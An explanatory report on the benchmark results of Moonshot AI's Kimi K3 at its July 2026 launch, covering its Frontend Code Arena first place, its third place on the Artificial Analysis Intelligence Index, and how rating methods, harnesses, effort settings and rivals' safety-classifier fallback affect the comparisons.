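# Kimi K3's benchmark results at launch in July 2026

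## What was Kimi K3, and who measured it at launch?

Kimi K3 is a large language model from Moonshot AI, a Beijing company whose backers include Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan. Moonshot put it on sale on 16 July 2026. At launch it ranked third in a widely followed index of general ability and first in a public vote on building web pages, which no Chinese model had led before. Moonshot also published a table comparing K3 with five rival models on dozens of benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them).

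### The model

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output. According to Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open model.

K3 uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. It is a mixture of experts, which means that much of the network consists of parallel blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. K3's router picks 16 of 896. The others are not used for that token, so running the model takes far less computation than its total size suggests. In all, 104 billion parameters are active per token, under 4% of the total, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card released with the weights. Moonshot had not disclosed the figure at launch, and some early coverage has a lower number. *Kimi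 K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, estimated 50 billion.

K3's context window, the amount of material it can process at one time, is about one million tokens. The model accepts images as well as text, which matters for some of the coding results because it can take a screenshot of the page it is building, check it for faults and revise the code.

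### Open weights, eleven days later

K3 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download the trained parameters and run them under the developer's licence. At launch, Moonshot sold access through its own apps and its API (the interface through which other companies' software calls the model) and said it would release the weights by 27 July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) pointed out that until then developers could not inspect or run K3 themselves. The first scores therefore describe a service hosted by Moonshot, which outsiders could not check against a copy of their own.

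Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, as scheduled. The software developer Simon Willison noted that day that the download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The licence lets anyone run the model, but the hardware limits who can, since Moonshot recommends linked systems of 64 or more AI chips.

K3 is released under Moonshot's own licence. A business that sells access to models as a service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if its revenue and that of its affiliates exceed $20 million over twelve months. The blog Interconnected called that threshold "comically low", since nearly every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Because of this restriction, "open weight" describes K3 better than "open source", and Willison credited Moonshot with sticking to the term "open weight".

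### The rivals, their dates and their prices

Moonshot's table compares K3 with two models from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Z.ai. Prices are those at K3's launch, in US dollars per million tokens.

| Model | Maker | Release in 2026 | Input | Output | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 23 April | $5 | $30 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 28 May | $5 | $25 | No |
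| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June; withdrawn 12 June, restored 1 July | $10 | $50 | No |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 13 June to subscribers; weights 16 June | $1.40 | $4.40 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 26 June to selected partners; 9 July to the public | $5 | $30 | No |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July; weights 27 July | $3 | $15 | Yes |

K3 costs three tenths of what Fable 5 does, for input and output alike. It was not cheap by the standards of Chinese models, though. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, put its output price beside GLM-5.2's $4.40 and the $0.87 of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4. Axios likewise found K3 closer in price to Anthropic's mid-range models than to the deep discounts of Moonshot's earlier releases. (Anthropic has since lowered its own top price: Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 and $40.)

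GLM-5.2 was the leading open-weight model before K3. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, reported that it had just taken the lead among open-weight models on the index where K3 later came third. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as K3, and reads only text, so Moonshot reports no scores for it on image tests.

By 16 July, beating Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 no longer meant beating the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes Fable 5 as the company's "most capable widely released model". When Fable 5 first appeared, it scored four points above Opus 4.8 on that index, according to *Behold Mythos!*, another DeepLearning.AI article. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April (*Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026). Two months later, its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) presented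 Sol as "our strongest model yet".

But neither older model had been out of date for long. Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's most capable generally available model when it was released at the end of May (Quartz, 2026). Fable 5 replaced it on 9 June, but three days later the US government placed export controls on the new model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone until 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). OpenAI also held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) gave the date of public access as 9 July, one week before K3's launch. So on the last day of June, most customers of the two American companies could get nothing better from them than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Beating those two models put K3 ahead of what the companies had been selling the public about two weeks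 earlier, but not ahead of the best models they had built.

### Who did the measuring

K3 ranked first on Frontend Code Arena, a leaderboard run by Arena, a company that ranks AI models by people's votes. Arena also labels this leaderboard "Code Arena: Frontend" and "Code Arena WebDev". Voters compare two web pages or apps that two models built from the same request, and pick the better one without knowing which model made which. Arena fits ratings to all the votes together, and K3's was 1,679. Because there is no answer key, the rating reflects which finished pages people prefer after looking at them and trying them out. That preference is much of what matters in web design, but it is little evidence of a model's ability in chemistry or bookkeeping.

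The third place came from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models itself on tasks fixed in advance. K3 scored 57 on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several such tests. Using the same procedure for every model removes many of the differences that arise when each developer reports its own results. The choice of tests and weights is still a judgement, and Artificial Analysis revises it, so index scores are comparable only within the same version. OpenAI's April post on GPT-5.5 lists ten tests in the index, while version 4.1, in use when K3 came out, has nine.

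Moonshot's own table is the broadest of the three bodies of evidence and the least independent. Moonshot chose which benchmarks to show, ran K3 on many of them itself, and wrote two of them, Kimi Code Bench and PerceptionBench. The launch post of 16 July has one version of the table, and the model card has a longer, partly revised one.

Even so, many of the figures in both versions come from other people's measurements. Moonshot copied some rivals' scores from public leaderboards, some from the rivals' own announcements and some from Artificial Analysis. Its figures for GDPval-AA, a test of office and professional work, come from Artificial Analysis for every model, including K3. When Moonshot's table and Artificial Analysis agree on a test like that, the agreement doesn't confirm the result, because both report the same measurement.

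### Harness, reasoning effort and fallback

Many of these tests are agentic benchmarks, in which the model uses tools over many steps to finish a task instead of giving one answer. To do this, the model needs a harness, which is software that supplies the tools, keeps the history of the work and carries out the actions the model chooses. Moonshot mainly used three harnesses: its own Kimi Code, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. An agentic score measures the model and harness together, so the same model can score differently in a different harness.

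K3 is particularly sensitive to the choice of harness because Moonshot trained it to work with all of its earlier reasoning still in the history. Moonshot warned in the launch post that quality may become "highly unstable" if a harness fails to pass that reasoning back. In a toy example from the model card, K3 lists five numbers in its private reasoning and tells the user three of them, and the user then asks for the other two. K3 can answer easily if its reasoning is in the history, but otherwise it has no record of those numbers. A long coding job relies on earlier reasoning in the same way many times over, so a tester who used an unsuitable harness could get a poor score caused more by the harness than by the model.

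Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model thinks before it answers. According to Anthropic's announcement of Opus 4.8, the model uses more tokens and gives better results at higher settings, and responds faster at lower ones. Opus 4.8 defaults to "high", with "xhigh" and "max" above that. K3 launched with only "max", so every K3 score in Moonshot's tables comes from that setting. Moonshot promised low and high settings for later, and the model card now lists both.

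Most of the rivals in those tables also ran at max. The exception is GPT-5.5, which ran at xhigh, presumably because OpenAI first offered a max setting with GPT-5.6. Each company decides what "max" means, so models running at max may not do equal amounts of thinking. Max is also not always the highest setting. GPT-5.6 has an "ultra" mode, in which several copies of the model divide up the work, but Moonshot's comparison uses Sol at max.

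Effort also makes the prices above harder to compare, because users pay for the tokens a model uses for thinking, and a model with a low price per token may use more of them. Willison's post on GLM-5.2 cites a count by Artificial Analysis, in which GLM-5.2 used about 43,000 output tokens per task on the index, compared with 35,000 for Kimi K2.6, an older Moonshot model.

Fallback concerns Claude Fable 5. Anthropic runs that model behind safety classifiers, smaller automated systems that block requests resembling dangerous work, above all in cybersecurity. A blocked request need not go unanswered, because another Claude model can take it over, and in Anthropic's own arrangement that model is Opus 4.8. A Fable 5 score marked "with fallback" is therefore a blend, with Opus 4.8 doing whatever the classifiers kept from Fable 5. (Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model without these classifiers,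 but only approved customers can use it, and Moonshot's tables leave it out.)

The share of Opus 4.8 answers in the blend varies by test. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it acknowledged at the end of June that a newly added one would interrupt routine coding and debugging more often. Fallback is therefore most likely to lower Fable 5's score on coding benchmarks. The blended score is close to what customers would see, since they get the blocking along with the model, but it probably understates the capability of the model Anthropic had built.

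### Moonshot's own verdict

Moonshot AI wrote that K3's overall performance "still trails the most powerful proprietary models", which it named as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It described K3 as "consistently outperforming other tested models", which in its table were Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2. In the same post, it listed "a noticeable gap in user experience" behind Fable 5 and Sol as one of K3's limitations.

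Some coverage overstated Moonshot's claim. On launch day, Gordon reported in Fortune that Moonshot said K3 "substantially outperformed" GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In its post, Moonshot used those words about a single test, in which each model had up to 24 hours to speed up four pieces of code for graphics chips. Overall, Moonshot ranked K3 behind Sol and Fable 5 and ahead of the other three models.

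## How did K3 come first on the Frontend Code Arena, and what does 1,679 mean?

K3 came first because people comparing pairs of anonymous web apps chose K3's more often than any other model's, after adjusting for the strength of its opponents. Its score of 1,679 is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. K3 led Claude Fable 5 by 48 points, which means it would be expected to win about 57 of every 100 votes between the two.

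### How one vote works

A vote begins with a user's request, such as Arena's example of a markdown editor (a program for writing simply formatted text) with a dark mode. The two anonymous models each plan and build the app, using tools that create, read and edit files. They can revise what they have written, and the user can watch both apps being built.

The user gets two running websites or apps to test, can ask for changes, and then picks the better one. Arena says voters assess whether the app does its job, whether it is clear and responsive, and whether it matches the request. Taste and looks also count, and a voter who cares mostly about animation gets one vote, the same as a voter who checks that a calculator app adds correctly.

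The models' names appear as soon as the user votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous affect the ranking, which makes it hard for a company's fans to push its model up the leaderboard. Arena also filters out votes where a model's identity has leaked and votes from users whose voting looks statistically abnormal (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026).

Anyone can vote on Arena, which describes its community as a mix of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. K3's first place therefore reflects the preferences of a large, self-selected crowd, not a panel of professional web designers. Axios reported on launch day that "developers" preferred K3 to every leading US model for front-end coding (building the part of a website or app that users see and handle), but developers are only one of the groups Arena lists.

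### From votes to a score

Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method for ranking things that people have compared two at a time. It gives each model one number. If two models have scores A and B, the expected probability that the first beats the second is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

When the scores are equal, the exponent is zero and each model has a 50% chance of winning. A model with a 400-point lead has odds of ten to one in its favor. The 400 is a convention from chess ratings, and a different number would rescale the scores without changing any prediction.

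The formula uses only the difference between A and B, so adding 500 points to every model's score wouldn't change any of the predictions. A score of 1,679 therefore has meaning only relative to other scores on the same board. It isn't a number of tasks solved or a mark out of a maximum, and it can't be meaningfully compared with a score from another board, such as Arena's board for text.

Arena's software finds the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable. This lets it compare models that have rarely been matched against each other. If K3 and Opus 4.8 have each been matched against Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 many times, those results are good evidence of how K3 would do against Opus 4.8.

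Chess ratings, by contrast, change a little after each game, which suits players because they improve and decline. A given version of a language model is supposed to stay the same, so Arena can fit scores to all the votes at once. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) points out that, if true scores exist, scores fitted to the whole batch settle on them, while scores updated one game at a time never do.

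New and leading models may also appear in more battles than others. This alone doesn't inflate their scores, because Arena (then called LMArena) built a reweighting step into its published ranking software to treat models with fewer battles fairly.

Ties are harder to handle because the basic Bradley–Terry model allows only a win or a loss. The usual solution is to count a tie as half a win for each side. Vichare, Angelopoulos and colleagues did this in *WebDev Arena* when they calculated win rates on an earlier version of the board. In their data from early 2025, about 26% of votes were ties of some kind.

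Under that treatment, an expected 57% is K3's share of points, with a tie giving each model half a point. If a quarter of the votes between K3 and Fable 5 were ties, K3 would win about 44 or 45 votes in 100, Fable 5 would win about 30 or 31, and the rest would be ties.

### K3's lead on 16 July

Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first for Chinese models* and The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* gave the scores of the top three models. The table adds two more of the models from Moonshot's comparison. The last column comes from the formula above.

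| Model | Arena score, 16 July | K3's lead | Expected share of votes for K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,679 | | |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,631 | 48 | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,618 | 61 | 59% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1,587 | 92 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,562 | 117 | 66% |

K3 leads Fable 5 by 48 points. Dividing 48 by 400 gives 0.12, and 10 to the power of 0.12 is about 1.32, so the odds are 1.32 to 1 in K3's favour. That gives K3 a 57% chance of winning (1.32 divided by 2.32). Against Opus 4.8, its odds are nearly 2 to 1.

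The Decoder wrote that K3 beat every other model "by a wide margin", which is fair for this board, where neighbouring models are often only a few points apart. James (2026) used "beats" in the headline of a report for Tom's Hardware. But readers who take that to mean K3's pages were usually better will imagine a much bigger gap than 57 to 43.

K3 was probably more than 100 points ahead of the fifth rival, GPT-5.5. Arena had listed GPT-5.5 in late April, and on its board of 5 June 2026 the highest score of any model with a listed price was 1,567, for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5's ordinary entry therefore can't have been above 1,567 at that point, though scores drift a little as new votes and models arrive.

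The models did not run under entirely equal conditions. The only entry Arena logged for GPT-5.6 Sol on this board before K3's launch lists it at "xhigh" effort in OpenAI's Codex harness. K3 ran at max, its only setting at the time. It is hard to say which model this favoured, because Sol had a harness made for it but also had a higher effort setting that Arena didn't use.

Fable 5's score was 1,654 on Arena's board of 19 June 2026, 23 points higher than in July. Arena recalculated the score on 12 July, using only votes from 1 July onwards. It gave no reason in its log, but Fable 5 had returned from its suspension on 1 July with an extra classifier that could interrupt routine coding.

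So Fable 5 may have been slightly worse at web development when K3 beat it than it was in June. This is a guess, because part of the drop could have come from chance or from new opponents. GLM-5.2 also lost six points between the two dates. If Fable 5 had kept its June score, K3 would still have led, but by only 25 points, or about 54% of votes. The July score is the right one for a customer deciding what to use in July, but the smaller gap may be a better guide to how close Moonshot had come to the best model Anthropic could build.

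### Could the lead have been luck?

Each score is estimated from a limited number of votes, so Arena publishes it with a 95% confidence interval. This is a margin of error, calculated so that 95% of such intervals would contain the score that unlimited voting would give.

Arena also uses the intervals to calculate a "rank spread", the best and worst places a model could plausibly hold. One model counts as clearly ahead of another only if its whole interval lies above the other's. On Arena's board of 12 February 2026, for example, the top two models had 1,567 points, plus or minus 17, and 1,560, plus or minus 15. Those intervals overlap, so each model had a rank spread of first to second. The third model, at 1,503 plus or minus 8, was clearly third.

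On the same board, a model with 1,625 votes had a margin of 17 points, and one with 9,892 votes had a margin of 8. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), its policy of 30 April, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model is listed. Margins shrink roughly with the square root of the number of votes, so 1,000 votes would mean a margin of about 22 points. Even if K3 and Fable 5 had each received only that minimum, their margins would have added up to 44 points, just under K3's lead of 48. K3 is therefore unlikely to have come first through luck in the sampling of votes.

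Arena did mark the July result as preliminary, but for a different reason. Since September 2025 it has used that label for models that collected votes anonymously before release, and it keeps the label until enough new votes come in afterwards. K3 had a score on the day it went on sale, so given the 1,000-vote minimum, Moonshot must have supplied it to Arena earlier.

Public voting did not quickly overturn the result. Eight days after the launch, Arena was still promoting K3's win over Fable 5.

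### Six domains out of seven

Arena also ranks models separately in seven domains, which its staff derived from more than 250,000 user prompts. K3 led in six of them:

- Reference-based design, meaning sites modelled on a known product or interface, such as a Windows 95 desktop with draggable windows.
- Brand, marketing and informational websites, such as company pages and portfolios.
- Data and analytics applications, such as dashboards and a cryptocurrency tracker.
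- Consumer products and platforms, such as shops, booking services and social apps.
- Simulations, such as physics demonstrations or a tool for exploring derivatives.
- Content creation and editing tools, such as logo makers and drawing programs.

The seventh is gaming, where K3 came second. Arena's example is a chess game that highlights legal moves, detects checkmate and keeps a move history.

K3 evidently did well across categories, which counts in its favour because a model could top the overall board with very attractive landing pages and mediocre work on everything else. Dashboards also have to handle data, and simulations have to behave properly when the user moves a slider.

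The six wins are not fully independent, however. Arena lets one prompt count in several domains. A request for a dashboard in the style of a well-known company's product belongs under both data applications and reference-based design, which covers about 29% of prompts, so a vote for K3 counts in both. All seven domains also share the same voters and judging method, so a general preference for K3's visual style would affect the results in all of them.

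### The first Chinese model on top

Notebookcheck and The Decoder both reported that K3 was the first Chinese model to lead this board. The board's history supports that claim, but it also makes K3's win look less sudden than it did in much of the launch coverage.

Chinese models had been near the top of Arena's web-development rankings for a while. In early 2025, Vichare and colleagues reported that DeepSeek's R1 was third on the earlier board, WebDev Arena, behind two Claude models. Arena started a new board in November 2025 and carried no votes over. By 12 February 2026, the best Chinese model on the new board was from Z.ai, in sixth place with 1,449 points, and Moonshot's best was eighth with 1,447. The leader, from Anthropic, was 118 points ahead of Z.ai's model.

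In the spring, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 reached third place, and in April Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 entered in sixth. On 5 June, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max was at 1,537, 30 points behind Claude Opus 4.7, so it would be expected to win 46% of votes between the two. Anthropic then released Fable 5, which entered at 1,654. On 19 June the best Chinese model was GLM-5.2, at 1,593. It trailed Fable 5 by 61 points, about twice the earlier gap, but no model cheaper than Fable 5 scored higher than it did.

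Before K3 arrived, an open-weight Chinese model already ranked above Opus 4.8 on this board. K3 then passed Fable 5 as well. Its win came a little over five weeks after Fable 5's release, though Arena gave the gap as six.

With K3, Moonshot rose from the high teens to first place in one release, a much larger jump than China's as a whole. Its K2.6 model had slid from sixth to 18th by July as newer models entered above it, and Arena had placed the more recent Kimi K2.7 Code 19th overall and third among open models.

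The claim to be first also applies only to Arena. A Chinese model had led Design Arena, a separate site where people vote blind on AI-generated designs, almost four weeks earlier. Gizmochina (2026) reported Design Arena's 20 June announcement that GLM-5.2 had taken first place for web pages made in a single round, ahead of Fable 5. K3 has ranked first on Design Arena too. Because the two sites have different voters, this is decent evidence that K3's Arena result didn't just reflect one group's tastes.

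### How K3 did outside web design

K3 ranked high but not first on Text Arena, where people vote on written answers. An anonymous news digest, Daily News' *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Enters Arena.ai Top 10*, ranked it ninth with 1,486 points. Another Daily News summary, from late July, ranked it 11th with 1,485 points, with Claude models in the top six places.

K3 ranked eleventh on Text Arena, 23 points behind Fable 5, which led with 1,508. That difference gives Fable 5 an expected 53% of the votes against K3. Scores at the top of Text Arena are so close that a small change can move a model several places, and the same caution applies to K3's first place on the Frontend Code Arena. Still, K3 led Fable 5 for web pages and trailed it for text, so its advantage in July was specific to front-end work.

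Agent Arena measures what happens while people use models for longer jobs, rather than relying on votes alone. It tracks whether users download the files, complain, retry or have to correct the model. K3 came fourth overall. It ranked first on confirmed success (finishing the task), but 14th on steerability (how well it responds to correction) and 17th on recovering from errors on the command line, where a model types instructions directly to the computer.

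The 14th and 17th places are poor evidence that K3 does less well when a job doesn't go smoothly, because Arena has since rewritten both measures. The old steerability score checked only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model gained nothing by avoiding the mistake. The old recovery score had the same flaw, and it also misjudged some failures, for instance by counting an empty search as an error. Arena says many models' scores shifted when it replaced the recovery measure in October. K3's first place for confirmed success is stronger evidence, because Arena renamed that measure "Task Completion" in November without changing how it works, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026).

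### What a vote on a web page can miss

Voting suits frontend work because people can detect when a page is ugly or confusing, while a program that checks whether the code runs can't. Arena's voters also write their own requests, so a developer can't just train a model on a fixed list of answers.

But voters judge what is on the screen, so a model could win votes despite neglecting things they can't see. Arena also shows the code, but voters don't have to read it, and in a few minutes of clicking they won't learn whether a shop stores passwords safely, whether a blind customer could use it, or whether another programmer could extend it.

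Short requests make taste matter even more. The median request on the predecessor board was 11 tokens long, about one brief sentence. Someone who types "Build a game of chess" leaves the colours, layout, extra features and animations to the model. A model whose defaults people find attractive will do well, even if it is no better at following a detailed specification. Arena says users have since become more ambitious, but many of the examples it published in 2026 are still a sentence or two long.

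The old board also had many repeated prompts. A large share of its votes came from sample prompts on the main screen, and users had asked for a clone of the code editors VS Code or Cursor more than 4,000 times. Vichare and colleagues removed the duplicates, which cut the votes from 103,096 to 61,473. The order of the models barely changed, but the leader's margin over second place fell from 117 points to 102, which suggests that the rankings are more reliable than the exact size of a lead.

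The votes also can't show whether the winning page was good, because a model can gain points by failing less often than its opponents. In the same data, voters chose "both bad" 18% of the time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, mentions in *Text Arena (Coding)*, its description of the older board, that voters there also saw apps with errors.

The required output format can matter more than any of this. Vichare and colleagues tested several models with and without a rigid output template, and all of them scored 13 to 89 points higher without it. The largest gain rests on only 405 votes, but the experiment shows that changing the harness, the software around the model, can shift a score by as much as K3's lead over Fable 5. Arena has since rebuilt the system, but people who use K3 with a different harness still may not see the same advantage.

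### Private testing and Arena's response

The best-known criticism of Arena is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a paper from researchers at Cohere, Princeton, Stanford and other institutions. It found that companies had tested models privately on Arena before they appeared on the leaderboard, and had reported scores selectively. It also found that makers of proprietary models got far more data from the platform than makers of open ones, which helped them tailor models to it, and that Arena had dropped many models without notice.

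Private testing can inflate a score in two ways, which need different remedies. The first is luck. If a company submits ten equally good variants, each with a margin of error of 16 points, and publishes the best result, the winner will on average score about 13 points above its true level. That is far too little to explain a lead of 48 points. New votes after the release remove this advantage, which is the purpose of Arena's "preliminary" label.

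The other way is to learn what voters like. A company can try variants with different visual styles, keep the most popular one and train the next model accordingly. New votes won't remove that gain, because voters do prefer the result. The leaderboard doesn't measure whether this makes the model more useful to someone building a website for a business.

Arena argues in its FAQ that private testing benefits everyone, because companies always try many versions privately and Arena lets the public take part. Under its policy, every provider may test several variants, and Arena may give providers conversation data from those tests to help them improve their models. Arena also publishes its ranking code, some of its voting data, a log of changes and a list of retired models, which answers part of the paper's complaint about secrecy.

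They don't fully address it, because the April policy doesn't require a provider to disclose how many variants it tried. The policy also lets the provider choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request, which could include design advice for web pages. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version of the same policy, doesn't include that permission. Arena also has a commercial interest, because it sells evaluations to the laboratories whose models it ranks.

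Anthropic and OpenAI could also test privately under the same rules, and the 2025 paper described unequal access to data that favoured companies like them. Private testing is a good reason to doubt that a 48-point lead on Arena would carry over in full to ordinary use, but it gives little reason to think that Moonshot's rivals would have won if no company had tested privately.

Style may also affect the votes. For written answers, Arena can estimate how much presentation sways voters and correct for it, which it calls style control. It is much less clear what to correct for in web pages, because a page's appearance is part of what the user asked for.

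### Eleven days at the top

K3 kept first place for about eleven days. On 27 July, Arena added Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings. Daily News' *Claude Opus 5 with Max Reasoning Tops LMSYS Arena Leaderboards* reported that the max setting entered in first place and the default setting, high, in third, which probably put K3 second. K3 had already lost the lead when Moonshot released its weights that same day.

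Arena then listed several stronger models: Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, Claude Opus 5.5 later that month, and Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

On 23 November 2026, K3 was not in the top fifteen on Arena's board for reference-based design, one of the six domains it had led in July. Opus 5.5 was first with 1,851 points, and a version of Google's Gemini 4 was 15th with 1,723. If K3 scored no higher than the Gemini model, voters would be expected to choose Opus 5.5 over K3 at least 68% of the time. When K3 launched, its lead over Opus 4.8 was slightly smaller than this gap. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer Moonshot model that Arena had added in October, was also missing from the top fifteen.

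## Why did K3 rank third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index?

K3 ranked third because only Claude Fable 5 (60) and GPT-5.6 Sol (59) had higher weighted averages across the nine tests in the index. K3 scored 57. Its leads over Claude Opus 4.8 (56) and GPT-5.5 (55) were too small to mean much, but its lead over GLM-5.2 (51), previously the best open-weight model, was much clearer.

### Nine tests and their weights

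Artificial Analysis (2026) published the weights for version 4.1 on 16 June, a month before K3 came out, so it didn't choose them with K3's results in mind.

| Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | Produce reports, spreadsheets and other files for 220 work tasks from 44 occupations | 20% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Finish 89 computing jobs by typing commands, in areas such as software engineering and security | 16% |
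| τ³-Bench Banking | Serve simulated bank customers, following about 700 policy documents | 14% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer 2,158 very hard academic questions | 12% |
| AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions without looking anything up, and admit when it doesn't know | 12% |
| SciCode | Write Python programs for scientific problems | 8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | 6% |
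| AA-LCR | Answer questions that depend on about 100,000 tokens of documents | 6% |
| CritPt | Solve 70 unpublished physics problems at research level | 6% |

Other organisations wrote most of the tasks. GDPval comes from OpenAI, the banking test from the company Sierra, and Terminal-Bench from a group that includes Stanford researchers. Artificial Analysis wrote AA-Omniscience and AA-LCR, and it runs and grades OpenAI's tasks with its own method, called GDPval-AA.

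Grading is fairly mechanical for most of the tests. A model passes a Terminal-Bench task only if the finished work passes every automated check. In the banking test, a program inspects the bank's database after the conversation to see, for instance, whether the model opened the dispute the customer asked for. The model gets no credit if the database is wrong, even if its replies were polite and plausible.

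GDPval-AA is different because tasks such as writing a sales report have no answer key. AI judges compare files from two anonymous models for the same task and choose the better response. Artificial Analysis then uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn those choices into ratings, as Arena does with human votes. The most heavily weighted test in the index therefore also depends on preference, but the judges are AI models that have read the task and the files.

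### How the scores make 57

Artificial Analysis scores each test from 0 to 100, multiplies each score by the test's weight, and adds up the results. A GDPval-AA rating isn't a percentage, so Artificial Analysis first converts it by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. K3's rating of 1,668 becomes 0.584, or 58.4%.

AA-Omniscience enters the average as two figures. Accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, has a weight of 8%. The other 4% goes to the "non-hallucination rate", which is 100% minus the hallucination rate explained below. With K3's launch figures, the sum looks like this:

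| Component | K3's score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | 58.4 | 20% | 11.7 |
| AA-Omniscience accuracy | 46 | 8% | 3.7 |
| AA-Omniscience non-hallucination | 49 | 4% | 2.0 |
| The other seven tests together | about 58 | 68% | about 39.7 |
| Index | | 100% | 57 |

The last component, calculated by working backwards from the total, shows that K3 did about as well on office tasks as it did on average on everything else. Its overall score therefore didn't depend on an unusually strong GDPval-AA result.

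However, more than a third of K3's gain over Kimi K2.6, Moonshot's earlier model, came from GDPval-AA, one of the index's nine tests. K3's rating on that test was 478 points higher than K2.6's 1,190, which added almost five points to its index score. K3's total gain on the index was 13 points.

### Third place, and a one-point lead

The table shows the standings on 17 July, based on Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) and its separate results for K3. GPT-5.5's index score is from June.

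| Model | Index | GDPval-AA rating | Cost per index task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 1,760 | $2.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 1,748 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | 1,668 | $0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 | 1,600 | $1.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | 1,494 | $0.99 |
| GLM-5.2 | 51 | 1,514 | $0.32 |

Fable 5's score includes answers from Opus 4.8 to requests that the safety classifiers blocked. K2.6 scored 43 in June, and K3's 13-point gain over K2.6 implies that K2.6 scored about 44 in July.

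Some outlets reported that K3 came fourth because they counted two effort settings of GPT-5.6 Sol as separate entries. Artificial Analysis counted each model once, at its best setting, which put K3 third. Third is the more useful rank for most readers, who want to know how many models did better than K3.

It is harder to say whether K3, which scored 57, was better than Opus 4.8, which scored 56. Artificial Analysis publishes index scores as whole numbers, so the actual gap could be anywhere from almost zero to almost two points. Even a full point is a small difference. K3's score would have changed by that much if it had passed 17 more or 17 fewer of its 267 attempts at Terminal-Bench jobs (89 jobs, three attempts each), or if its GDPval-AA rating had been 100 points higher or lower.

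An update three weeks later gives some idea of how much the scores can change when the models stay the same. On 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the AI models that grade three of the tests and adopted a corrected version of the banking test. Most scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. GLM-5.2, which had 51 points in July, had 53 by mid-August, according to a comparison in Willison (2026).

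A one-point lead is therefore too small to establish an order. Artificial Analysis (2026) didn't treat it as decisive either, and described K3's intelligence as "comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5". K3's six-point lead over GLM-5.2 is much stronger evidence of a real difference. Sol's two-point lead over K3 falls between these cases, though Sol also had the higher GDPval-AA rating.

### Office work

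In GDPval-AA, the model works alone in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can run code, search the web and open the files that come with the task. It has up to 250 turns to produce finished files. All models use Stirrup, Artificial Analysis's own harness. This is fairer than letting each company choose a harness, but a model that works best with its own company's harness may do worse in Stirrup than it does for customers.

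Under the Bradley–Terry formula, K3's 68-point lead over Opus 4.8 means judges would be expected to prefer K3's files about 60% of the time. Against Fable 5, which was 92 points ahead, K3's expected share is 37%.

Artificial Analysis sets human performance at 1,000 on this scale. Taken literally, K3's rating would mean that judges prefer its work to the human baseline about 98% of the time. That doesn't show that K3 can replace 98% of professionals or beat them at their jobs, because the judges are AI models, the tasks come with written instructions and reference files, and mistakes have no real consequences.

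GDPval-AA ratings also change over time, so a rating is only comparable with others from the same date. Between mid-June and mid-July, Fable 5 fell from 1,818 to 1,760, Opus 4.8 from 1,638 to 1,600 and GPT-5.5 from 1,531 to 1,494, probably in large part because Artificial Analysis had added stronger models to the comparison.

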